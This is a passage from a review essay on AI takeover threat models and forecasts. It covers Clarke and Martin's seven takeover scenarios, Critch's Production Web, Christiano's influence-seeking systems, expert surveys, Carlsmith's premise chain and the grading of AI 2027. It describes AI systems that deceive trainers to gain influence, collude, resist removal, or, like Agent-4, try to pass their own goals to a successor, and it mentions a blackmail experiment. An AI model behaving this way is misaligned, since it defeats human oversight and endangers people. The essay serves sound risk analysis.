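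*Threat Model Literature Review*, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, criticizes Carlsmith's report for not explaining how an APS system would be developed, which makes it hard to derive concrete research questions from the report. The review also suggests that Cotra's detailed training method may be unnecessary, because anything that produced a competent, creative planner would pose a similar threat. Both criticisms can be right, because someone designing a test has to know where to look for the system's plans, although someone estimating the danger may need to know only that such a planner exists.

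### Three takeover stories

In *Distinguishing AI Takeover Scenarios*, Clarke and Martin (2021) compared seven accounts of what could happen next. In all seven, AI systems whose goals are undesirable by human standards end up making the most important decisions about the future. They found that three variables were enough to tell the accounts apart.

*Speed* is whether AI abilities suddenly improve much faster than past progress would suggest. *Polarity* is whether one system takes over or many do. *Alignment* concerns the systems' goals and how those goals went wrong. The failure is *outer* if developers train an AI for the wrong goal and it pursues that goal, as when an AI trained to raise sales defrauds customers. It is *inner* if the AI picks up a different goal during training, such as never being switched off.

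In the "brain-in-a-box" story, a single AI rapidly becomes superhuman at everything, in a world much like today's, and nobody can stop it. Many people know this story from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The alignment failure can be outer or inner, and Clarke and Martin doubted that the difference would matter much, since the AI would seize control either way. People might find it easier to bargain early on with an AI whose goal they could understand.

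*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a less dramatic scenario called the Production Web. Companies adopt software that advises managers, and later let it replace the managers. The automated firms trade with one another faster than regulators can follow. They sell people cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court that they have harmed anyone. By the time people agree that the firms' aims conflict with human survival, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them. The machines gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

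*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two kinds of failure, the second caused by AI systems that seek influence. Such systems will score well in training, because pleasing their trainers is a good way to get influence. In this scenario, they do useful work throughout the economy, until people could no longer recover if many of them failed at once. Then a war or a cyberattack sets off a cascade of failures, and the surviving systems are too sophisticated for people to remove.

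The DeepMind review found this plausible but vague about which systems would fail and how. It also asked why people wouldn't keep humans in charge of critical infrastructure such as the military, and noted that there was then little evidence of AI systems seeking power. Anthropic's blackmail experiment has since provided some, though only in a constructed test.

### Changing one variable at a time

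Small changes turn these stories into one another. If somebody in the brain-in-a-box story publishes the breakthrough, so that many groups have such systems within months, the story becomes Critch's "flash economy", in which the three leading systems divide the Earth among themselves to avoid a war. If the same events take years, the result is the Production Web. If the systems in the Production Web pursue influence for its own sake instead of production, the story becomes part 2 of *What failure looks like*.

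In a variant of Christiano's scenario, one of the many AI systems buys more hardware, improves itself, outpaces the others and takes over alone. This is close to the first scenario, except that the world is already full of AI when it happens. Clarke and Martin take this variant from Daniel Kokotajlo.

| Scenario | Speed | Systems in control | Alignment failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Fast | One | Outer or inner |
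| Flash economy | Fast | Many | Outer |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | Slow | Many | Outer, mildest |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story | Slow | Many | Outer, worse |
| Production Web | Slow | Many | Outer, worst |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | Slow | Many | Inner |
| Soft takeoff leading to decisive advantage | Slow | One | Outer or inner |

If each variable had only two values, there would be eight combinations. The seven scenarios cover all of them except a fast multipolar takeover with an inner failure. That case is easy to imagine. A leaked breakthrough could let dozens of groups build superhuman systems within months, and each system could develop a hidden goal of its own.

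Three of the scenarios have the same combination of features and differ only in the degree of outer failure. In part 1 of *What failure looks like*, people train AI on things they can measure, such as reported crimes, which a police force can reduce by discouraging reports. The measures are good enough that life looks fine for a long time, and Clarke and Martin thought there was perhaps an even chance that the machines would leave some people alone. In the second scenario, also by Christiano, the measures are easier to fake. For example, a factory colludes with its auditors and reports excellent results without matching revenue. In the third, the Production Web, firms don't seek human approval at all.

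With cruder measures, people lose control sooner and see more accidents beforehand. The additional accidents make it harder to explain why people don't stop.

The speed variable describes how quickly AI improves, not how quickly disaster strikes. Disaster can be sudden even when AI improves gradually, as in part 2 of *What failure looks like*. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) compares gradual loss of control to the Flash Crash of 2010. Automated trading had spread through the stock market over years, but the crash temporarily wiped out almost $1 trillion in less than half an hour.

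### Why people would keep using dangerous AI

The slow stories depend on competitive pressure, though it isn't one of the three key variables. A fast story needs competition only to explain why somebody built the AI, but a slow one needs it to explain why thousands of people keep using AI systems that visibly misbehave. Martin found in a follow-up that slow stories need more competitive pressure but less capable AI, because the systems already control factories, money and perhaps weapons by the time they turn on people.

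The outcome also depends heavily on whether developers can repair misbehaviour as it appears. If repairs always work, there is no takeover, and if they never work, repeated accidents may frighten people into stopping. Martin thought the most dangerous case was in between, where repairs work on weak systems but fail on strong ones, because each success encourages people to hand more over to AI.

Countries have avoided using nuclear weapons as ordinary weapons of war, but they kept burning fossil fuels long after scientists warned about climate change. AI is more like fossil fuels if the profits come quickly and the damage comes late or falls on other people.

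Critics of the Production Web doubted that competition alone could cause this outcome. They argued that an AI aligned with its company's owners would report what was going wrong to the board, so the story must rely on ordinary misalignment. Critch replied that the board itself would have told the AI to stop consulting it, because meetings slowed the company down and its rivals had given them up. Every board might want all the companies to slow down together, but any company that did so alone would fall behind.

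If Critch is right, making each AI loyal to its owner isn't enough, and companies or governments also need ways to reach binding agreements. The critics made a good argument that keeping people alive would use very little of a machine economy's resources, so loyal AI systems would have strong reason to negotiate such an agreement themselves. Critch accepted that the share of resources would be tiny in the long run. The remaining disagreement is about the early years, when a firm that pursues only growth might get so far ahead that it doesn't need to negotiate.

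### What researchers expected

None of the seven scenarios comes with a probability. In August 2020, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett surveyed researchers at AI safety and governance organisations (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). They asked 135 people, of whom 75 replied, to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide 100 percent among the possible causes: a brain-in-a-box takeover, the two parts of *What failure looks like*, war, deliberate misuse, and "other scenarios".

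The median respondent gave the first three options a combined 50 percent. Each of the five named scenarios had a median between 10 and 12.5 percent, and "other scenarios" had the highest median, at 20 percent. Most of the alternatives respondents described in comments had no public write-up.

The medians are similar, but the researchers disagreed a lot. For every scenario, at least one gave a probability of 70 percent or more. Estimates differed from the mean by an average of 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario, compared with about 28 points if the respondents had split evenly into six camps, each certain of a different answer. They also had little confidence in their estimates, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

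These numbers don't measure how likely a catastrophe is, because respondents were asked to assume one. Earlier surveys did ask how likely one is. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes one from 2012–2014 in which people in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI put the chance at around 20 percent, and ordinary technical researchers at around 7 percent. People who think the subject is silly may not answer such surveys, which would push the estimates up.

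Carlier, Clarke and Schuett also conceded that the scenarios could overlap and that their definition of a catastrophe was ambiguous. It technically included a nuclear war that a safe AI would have prevented if anyone had built one. The survey took place more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that data on which scenarios experts find most plausible were still lacking.

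### Matching the features to the pathways

All of Clarke and Martin's scenarios begin with highly agentic, generally capable AI. They acknowledged this, and left agency out of their key variables because it didn't vary. They would have welcomed more stories about agentic AI with narrow abilities, such as a system that is superhuman only at hacking. Their scheme therefore describes what AI systems that plan ahead might do, but not how such systems could arise.

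The table below links the two kinds of feature. A dagger (†) marks a link that is only an inference. At least one source argues for each of the other links.

| Feature | Trained into one model | Assembled from parts | AI-driven research | New kind of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did anyone intend it? | Often, though it may be a by-product | Yes in a product, perhaps not in a market of agents | Perhaps only in outline† | Yes, if developers build planning in |
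| Where is the planning? | In the network's activity | In the links between parts | Wherever the resulting design puts it† | In a planning module or a learned world model |
| Can people read it? | Partly, through written reasoning | Mostly, while the parts exchange text† | Perhaps, but its origins are hard to trace† | They may find the objective without understanding it† |
| Speed | Gradual† | Gradual, with possible jumps | Accelerating, unless discoveries get hard too quickly | Sudden, though critics disagree |
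| Dominant systems | A few† | Many† | One, if the leader's advantage grows | One, if it arrives suddenly |
| Early sign | Success at longer jobs that are hard to check† | Groups that solve problems no member can | A speed-up that itself keeps growing† | Useful work from a small system that never imitated text† |
| Safety method it favours | Looking for plans inside the network† | Mapping how agents interact | Halting development before research runs itself | Work on motives before the system exists† |

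Two of the safety methods come from Chin, who sorts AI risks along seven dimensions and matches each to safety measures. If harm can arise from many interacting agents, Chin recommends mapping their interactions and building shared infrastructure for them. For a sudden takeover by one superintelligent system, Chin recommends doing most of the safety work before the system exists, for example by stopping development as models approach dangerous levels of automated research.

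That approach is harder to apply to gradual loss of control, because customers want the same general ability that causes the trouble. Chin therefore favours measures that come later, such as managing how society adopts AI and making sure people who lose their jobs can still meet their basic needs.

Carlsmith divides safety methods into those that shape an AI's motives and those that limit what it can do. Societies use both against theft, by teaching children that it is wrong and by making it difficult. But limits would do little to stop an AI that could easily take over in many different ways, so people would have to rely on its motives. In a slower takeoff, somewhat weaker AI systems could help to secure and monitor the stronger ones. Carlsmith writes about speed and power in general, so applying the argument to a new paradigm is an inference, and it holds only if Byrnes is right that such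 a system would arrive with little warning.

### Where the scheme strains

Claude fits the first three columns of the table at once, so the columns are better understood as factors that can combine than as exclusive categories. The rows are still useful because they allow separate answers for a single system. For example, OpenAI intended GPT-6 Astra to plan but did not intend it to hold back on safety research.

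Knowing how a planner arose also doesn't tell us which scenario will follow. Christiano wrote that the worry about influence-seeking is the same whether the reasoning happens inside one computer or is spread across an economy. Critch tells two versions of the Production Web, one in which companies automate management first and one in which they start with engineering, and both end the same way. The origin matters more for choosing a remedy. Christiano thought people might better understand and control a system if developers avoided training all of it together on its final results.

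Some features tend to go together, so the table contains fewer independent facts than it has rows. Speed and polarity are the clearest case. Suppose research speeds up tenfold while rivals still need six months to copy a discovery. The leader's six-month lead then equals five years of progress at the old pace. If copying also speeds up tenfold, the lead still equals only six months of progress at the old pace. A faster takeoff therefore makes a single dominant system more likely, but only to the extent that research speeds up more than copying does. Carlsmith thinks it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligence would have a decisive advantage in a fast takeoff. But that system would appear in a world that already contained many slightly weaker ones, including some from its own developer.

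It can be hard to say how many systems there are. If a company runs a thousand copies of one model, they could count as one AI or as a thousand. Carlsmith leans towards counting each copy separately, and suggests looking at what we want to learn from the count, which is whether the systems can coordinate, whether they have the same goals, and whether a flaw in one is likely to be present in the others. A thousand copies of a flawed model may share the flaw and still have different goals, if each copy is selfish. By these criteria, a market full of agents could be much closer to unipolar than it looks if most of them run on the same model.

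Other features are matters of degree. Christiano sees no clear line between outer failures, in which a system's measure of success has broken down, and inner failures, in which the system was never pursuing that measure. Critch objects to calling a system simply "aligned", because tiny imperfections add up over a million decisions.

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo goes further and proposes dropping the usual distinction between *misuse*, where people use AI to do harm, and *misalignment*, where the AI decides to do it. The intelligence agency with a superhuman hacking tool shows why someone might want to drop it. As the agency's officers hand more of the planning to the machine, the case moves from misuse to misalignment with no clear boundary. But the distinction is still useful for deciding whom to stop, at least while people still choose the targets.

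DeepMind's classification sorts threat models by the technical cause of misalignment and by how the misalignment leads to catastrophe. *Cheat sheet of AI X-risk* criticizes it for treating some technical causes too coarsely. Finer categories would describe each threat model more accurately but leave fewer models in each category to compare.

The most serious difficulty is that several of the stories begin alike, so the three variables are good at sorting finished stories but much less good at showing which one is under way. In late 2026 several companies had leading models, and progress had sped up at one of them without a sudden jump, which looks like the slow, multipolar half of Clarke and Martin's scheme. But Kokotajlo's story also starts this way and ends with one AI in control. Both parts of *What failure looks like* start this way too, and in part 2 the influence-seeking systems behave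 well for as long as that serves them.

### What a list of disasters leaves out

The seven stories differ in what the AI is like but hardly at all in how sensibly people act. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (Kendiukhov, 2026) argues that most takeover stories pit an extremely capable AI against a reasonably competent civilisation, perhaps because their writers want to persuade sceptics. A much weaker AI might be able to take over if people ignored warnings, or skipped a safety technique because it raised costs by 2 percent. In one of the paper's real examples, a bug at OpenAI reversed the sign of a model's reward. Training then pushed the model towards the sexually explicit text that its raters had marked down, and the team was asleep until the run had finished.

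Kendiukhov goes too far in saying that no very-low-competence scenarios seem to exist. Martin's 2021 follow-up sketched one, "Compounding Disasters", in which bad AI advice and runaway weapons weaken society until a modest AI can take over. A commenter on Kendiukhov's essay pointed out that incompetence could also protect people. AI research depends on many things going right, so an incompetent civilisation might wreck its own chip factories and laboratories before it built anything able to destroy it.

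Classifying only the failures also makes it harder to see what might prevent them. Critch noted that the forces behind the Production Web aren't always harmful. Companies sometimes compete to be safer, and one proposal would have private regulators compete to offer better solutions to AI risks, so that oversight could keep pace with the technology.

Some philosophers have therefore sorted survival scenarios instead. People might survive because technical barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough, because governments ban it, because its goals lead it to spare humanity, or because people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Any one of these would be enough for survival. If each had a 50 percent chance of failing, independently of the others, all four would fail only about 6 percent of the time. But if they tended to fail together, the risk could be as high as 50 percent.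 The incompetence Kendiukhov describes could cause them to fail together, since a civilisation that can't enforce a ban may also be careless about training and monitoring its AI systems.

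## How are pathways turned into forecasts, and how have the forecasts fared?

People turn a list of pathways into a forecast by attaching probabilities or dates to it. Some researchers treat the pathways as alternatives and estimate how soon at least one will succeed. Others break a single argument into steps and multiply the probabilities of the steps. Others write a single story with a date for every event. The best-known of these stories is *AI 2027*, and enough of its dates have passed for people to check its early predictions.

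### Whichever route comes first

The MTAIR project published a model of the alternatives in 2021 and summarised it in *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022). The model estimates when people will build "high-level machine intelligence", machines that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all economically important information-processing work. Such machines might not plan or understand power, so the model doesn't give a date for the first APS system.

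MTAIR includes seven routes. One is today's deep learning with ordinary improvements. The others are evolutionary algorithms, hybrids of learning and hand-written rules, designs taken from cognitive science, brain emulation, neuromorphic AI, and a catch-all for unforeseen methods.

In the model, a route succeeds once its software and hardware are both ready. To estimate when the hardware will be ready, the model divides a project's likely budget by the price of computation and compares the result with estimates of how much computation the route needs. Those estimates vary enormously. One starts from what a human brain computes between birth and adulthood, and another from what nervous systems computed over all of evolution. The model then takes the date of whichever route succeeds first.

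Suppose three routes have a 40, 20 and 10 percent chance of succeeding by some date, and that their outcomes are independent. The chance that all three fail is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 43 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 57 percent, well above the 40 percent for the best single route.

Now suppose all three routes need much cheaper chips, which have a 50 percent chance of arriving in time. Each route fails without the chips, so its chance of success with them must be double its overall chance. If the chips arrive, the chance that at least one route succeeds is 1 − 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 90 percent. Because they arrive only half the time, the overall chance is about 45 percent. A forecaster who overlooked this shared need would give an estimate 12 points too high. MTAIR avoids some of this error because its routes share the same estimates of budgets and computing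 costs.

Taking the earliest route's date as the forecast also tends to make the forecast too early. If three routes will all succeed in 2050, and a forecaster's guess for each is equally likely to be five years early or five years late, the earliest guess will be 2045 seven times out of eight.

But a route is complete only when its last requirement is met. If hardware and software will both be ready in 2050, the later of two such guesses will be 2055 three times out of four, so the forecast will usually be too late. MTAIR's researchers acknowledged both biases but didn't know which was larger and corrected for neither.

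They also acknowledged that the model handles feedback loops poorly. It therefore can't properly represent AI that speeds up the research behind its successors, the most important process in more recent forecasts.

### Multiplying the premises

Carlsmith divided the argument for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
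|---|---|---|
| APS systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some seek power in ways that do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

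Carlsmith called his estimate of about 5 percent highly unstable, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 percent. Modest changes to the individual probabilities can shift the estimate that much. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five gives 12 percent, and subtracting ten points from each gives less than 2 percent.

This method helps people see which premises they disagree about. For example, someone who gives the third premise 80 percent instead of 40, but accepts the other estimates, gets a total risk of about 10 percent.

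The main objection is that long chains of steps make the final estimate too low, because people hesitate to call any single step nearly certain, even when it is. If six steps each have a true probability of 90 percent given the earlier ones, the probability that all six happen is 53 percent. A cautious person who puts each step at 70 percent will get 12 percent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. Assuming a 50 percent chance of clearing each one, Silver put Trump's overall chance at about 2 percent, but Trump won the nomination.

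The mistake is easy to make because one step happening is evidence about whether the next will. A candidate who survives the early primaries is probably stronger than he looked. Similarly, if AI systems had already done a trillion dollars' worth of damage by seeking power, people would probably be worse at controlling them than hoped. But the damage might also frighten governments into acting, so it isn't obvious whether the later probabilities should rise or fall.

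A chain also counts only one way of reaching the outcome. Carlsmith's 5 percent, for example, leaves out cases where an intelligence agency uses a hacking tool that has no goals of its own. The bias can also favour pessimists, who can instead list everything that must go right for humanity to survive and multiply those probabilities. Carlsmith knew of such problems and added an appendix about multi-step arguments.

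### A story with dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, describes how AI might take over its own development within three years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had written a scenario in 2021 that correctly anticipated chain-of-thought reasoning, limits on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. The team wrote the new scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

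The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that builds AI mainly to speed up AI research. In early 2026, a model called Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI. Agent-2, which is trained continuously, triples the normal pace in January 2027, and Chinese spies steal it in February.

In March, thousands of copies of Agent-2 help to create Agent-3, which writes code better and faster than any person and does some of its reasoning in numbers that people can't read. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, but the company's algorithms improve only four times as fast as normal because faster coding doesn't remove the other bottlenecks. *AI 2027* estimates that this roughly doubles the overall pace of progress, since about half of progress comes from added computing power.

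Later in 2027, Agent-4 tries to make its successor share its goals, and the story splits. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on. American and Chinese superintelligences secretly compromise under cover of a peace agreement, and in 2030 the system they create together kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain restricts Agent-4's shared memory, brings in outside experts, discovers what Agent-4 is doing and shuts it down. The company then builds models that are easier to understand. Humanity survives, but a few dozen technology magnates and US officials may end up with most of the power.

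The year in the title was the authors' *most likely* year for AGI, which can be much earlier than their *median*, the date by which they thought AGI had a 50 percent chance of arriving. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029, and 45 percent later or never. Their most likely year would be 2027, but their median would fall in 2029, and they would see a 70 percent chance that AGI arrives after 2027 or never.

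*AI 2027* says in a footnote that its authors' medians ranged from 2028 to 2035. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. They kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying, as co-author Scott Alexander admitted in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He suggested treating the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, one that moves faster than about four-fifths of the possibilities.

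Several newspapers later reported that the authors had pushed back their prediction. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, complains that the articles compared the old most likely year with new medians. This made a real delay look longer than it was. The group acknowledged that it had not displayed its original medians very prominently.

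### Why detail persuades

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through the details produces specific hypotheses people can examine. If a story contains ten details, and each has an 80 percent chance of being right given that the earlier ones are, the whole story has about an 11 percent chance of being right, and *AI 2027* contains far more than ten details.

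Adding detail to a scenario can make it seem more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The combination can't be more likely than the suspension alone, but the second group's average estimate was more than three times as high. The invasion gave them a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

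*AI 2027* gives a reason for almost everything that happens in it. OpenBrain automates research because it is racing China, China steals the model because it is behind, and the theft makes the race worse. Each step makes the next seem natural, so a reader can easily think the whole scenario is much more likely than its authors would.

This is the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. When people see a list of premises with a probability for each, they may multiply the probabilities and get an estimate that is too low. When the same premises appear as events in a story, people may not multiply at all. A reader of *AI 2027* would do better to estimate how likely full automation of AI research is by a given date, whatever happens in China, before considering the rest of the plot.

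### Asking experts to weigh scenarios

Surveys can avoid some of these problems by asking many people about the same few scenarios. In a survey published in 2019, Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 about five scenarios of transformative AI. The median respondent gave a 50 percent chance that AI would be able to automate 90 percent of paid human tasks within 25 years and 99 percent of them within 50 years. People at the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than people at the other two.

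The Forecasting Research Institute asks its expert panel, LEAP, how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress are by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that doesn't transform society. In the rapid one, it outperforms every human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. In results published in November 2025, experts on average gave the slow scenario a 28 percent chance and the rapid one 23 percent, leaving about half for the moderate one.

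These scenarios describe what AI can do but not how it got there. An expert who gives the rapid scenario a 23 percent chance might expect recursive improvement, larger models or a new kind of AI, so the answers can't show which pathway experts consider likely.

The panel's more specific forecasts have often been too cautious. Benjamin Todd, a member of the panel, compared several groups' predictions with events (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). Most forecasters expected METR's 80 percent time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it got there in April. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

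Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most but still too low. He expected AI to solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It solved 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.

The largest error came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers. Their median date for AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

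In Todd's comparison, experts did better than superforecasters and the public, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by then. The errors were mainly about what AI systems can do and how much companies earn from them, so they don't show that people have underestimated everything about AI.

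### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* contains many specific predictions, so its authors could compare it with events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario on each measure, then combined the results. They concluded in February 2026 that progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The table shows some of the predictions, including later ones.

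| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| Best score on a benchmark of software repairs rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | Reached 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI reached this in October |
| Largest company's annualised revenue reaches $38 billion by September 2026 | Anthropic was at about $65 billion |
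| China combines its AI companies' efforts in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |
| China's best models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | About seven months behind |

The pace of progress can be used to estimate dates. In the story, AI goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65 percent of that pace, the same transition would happen 32 to 49 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved this window later, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

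The overall grade depends heavily on what is counted. METR's 80 percent time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the authors' original model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve they had published, which contained an error. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have raised the grade from about 65 to 75 percent.

By August 2026 the grade had risen to between 70 and 90 percent, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Revenue had grown quickly, but the authors had also dropped some older predictions, including those for the mid-2025 benchmarks, which had been far too optimistic, so some of the rise may come from the change in scoring. Todd called *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts, but relied on its authors' own figure for the overall pace.

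The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65 percent mostly reflected measures like benchmark scores and data-centre construction. AI's effect on the speed of research, which drives the scenario's plot, had reached only 17 percent of the predicted level. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue had since exceeded the scenario's forecast. That is good evidence that AI was becoming more useful to customers, but a company can sell many coding agents without its own research speeding up much.

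Some events also differed from the story in ways that a measure of pace can't capture. In the story, OpenBrain dominates the American industry, but at the start of 2026 several companies were competing for the lead. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores a variant in which two rivals are only a month behind OpenBrain. By August, the companies' security was arguably worse than in the story, since AI Futures Project noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against their own AI agents.

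### Later, then sooner again

The authors have published unusually detailed records of how their forecasts changed. The table gives the two longest records of their median forecasts for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
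| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland had brought his median forward by almost thirty years by the time *AI 2027* appeared. Both medians then moved later, partly because of a new model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous model had, in large part because it gave lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before full automation.

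The forecasts had been moving later, but in 2026 they moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company with such a system would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

By August, the group's preferred method was to extrapolate *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The simplest version assumes that the uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. If the uplift is now *u*, an Automated Coder requires an uplift of *U*, and the doubling time is *T*, the wait is

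*T* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)).

Kokotajlo estimated *u* at 2, *U* at 20 and *T* at five months, which gives 4.2 doublings and a wait of about 21 months, until May 2028. But nobody knows today's uplift precisely. METR had measured between 1.04 and 1.2, though it thought those figures were too low, and a survey of Anthropic's staff gave 4. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would make the forecast date a year later.

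The full model also used time horizons and revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this somewhat encouraging because he had chosen the inputs without calculating the results. But the group conceded that its members might have unconsciously picked inputs that matched what they already believed.

The final forecasts still differed greatly. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was November 2027, and he gave a 90 percent chance of one by April 2030. Lifland's median was January 2030, and he gave a 90 percent chance by October 2070. The two had worked together for years and used the same model, so most of the difference must come from their judgements about the model's inputs and about what it leaves out.

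After METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was now speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a large speed-up by November.

All the authors now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. At that point, a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. The authors gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

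The forecasters used several methods to reach these dates. Extrapolating AI's recent improvement at choosing research directions and experiments gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating staff members' reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. The forecasters then ran their existing model many times and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027.

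This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods rely on Anthropic's data and METR's interpretation of them. If METR overestimated the acceleration, several of the dates are too early for the same reason, just as a lack of chips would delay several of MTAIR's routes at once. Keeping only the runs that match is also risky when fewer than one in 25 do. So few matches may mean that the model itself is wrong, and its authors were still trying to work out why it had failed.

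In February, the research speed-up was among the measures furthest behind the story, but by November it was ahead. Some of that change was real progress, but much of it probably came from better evidence about what was happening inside one company. The authors' biggest revision in 2025 was to expect less of this speed-up, but METR's estimate suggests their original view was closer to the truth.

Since August, the group has forecast when these milestones would arrive if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible. Only some of its earlier forecasts assumed this, so the new dates can't be compared exactly with the old medians. A law that slowed development could delay all of these milestones without showing that the forecasts were wrong.

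Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that timelines should be shorter, but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He thought some people had paid too little attention to earlier evidence and were now overreacting to METR's report, treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a serious possibility. He advised making plans that would work whether the crucial events come in 2027 or later.

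## How are sets of scenarios built and used to choose policy?

In *scenario planning*, planners describe several plausible futures and check how a policy would do in each, so the policy doesn't depend on one forecast being right. The goal is a plan that works whether the crucial events come in 2027 or ten years later. Katzke, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, recommends the method for AI because AI forecasts have been so unreliable. AI experts give different answers to the same survey question when its wording changes. In one tournament, experts and superforecasters debated for months, with incentives to persuade one another, and still disagreed about the risk of extinction from AI.

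### Starting with two questions

In the simplest method, planners choose two important uncertainties and two extreme outcomes for each. For example, AI progress could be fast or gradual, and one developer or several could lead it. This gives a grid of four squares, and the planners write a story for each about how the world got there.

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, July 2025), from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios based on these two questions. In "Plateau", technical limits confine AI to narrow uses. In "Big AI", a few companies sell capable agents and come to control their markets. In "Diplomacy", a serious accident slows development; in "Arms Race", the United States and China compete for a decisive advantage; and in "Take-off", automated research leads to superintelligence. Each scenario has two endings.

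Plateau, a scenario in Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, has two endings. In 2027 a leading company bets on one enormous training run. If the run disappoints, AI shares crash, but cheap local models keep improving everyday life. If it succeeds, a rival soon publishes a similar model with safeguards against misuse. Researchers break the safeguards by December, and hackers use the model to attack shops, transport networks and local governments. A minister who reads both endings can see that better cyber defences would prevent a great deal of harm in the second and waste only a little money in the first.

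Plateau's timeline has already proved partly wrong. In the scenario, coding agents are routine by mid-2026, which happened, but by the end of that year progress has nearly stalled and investors have lost interest. Instead, progress sped up at one leading company and revenues soared. A plateau could still come later.

### Combining many questions

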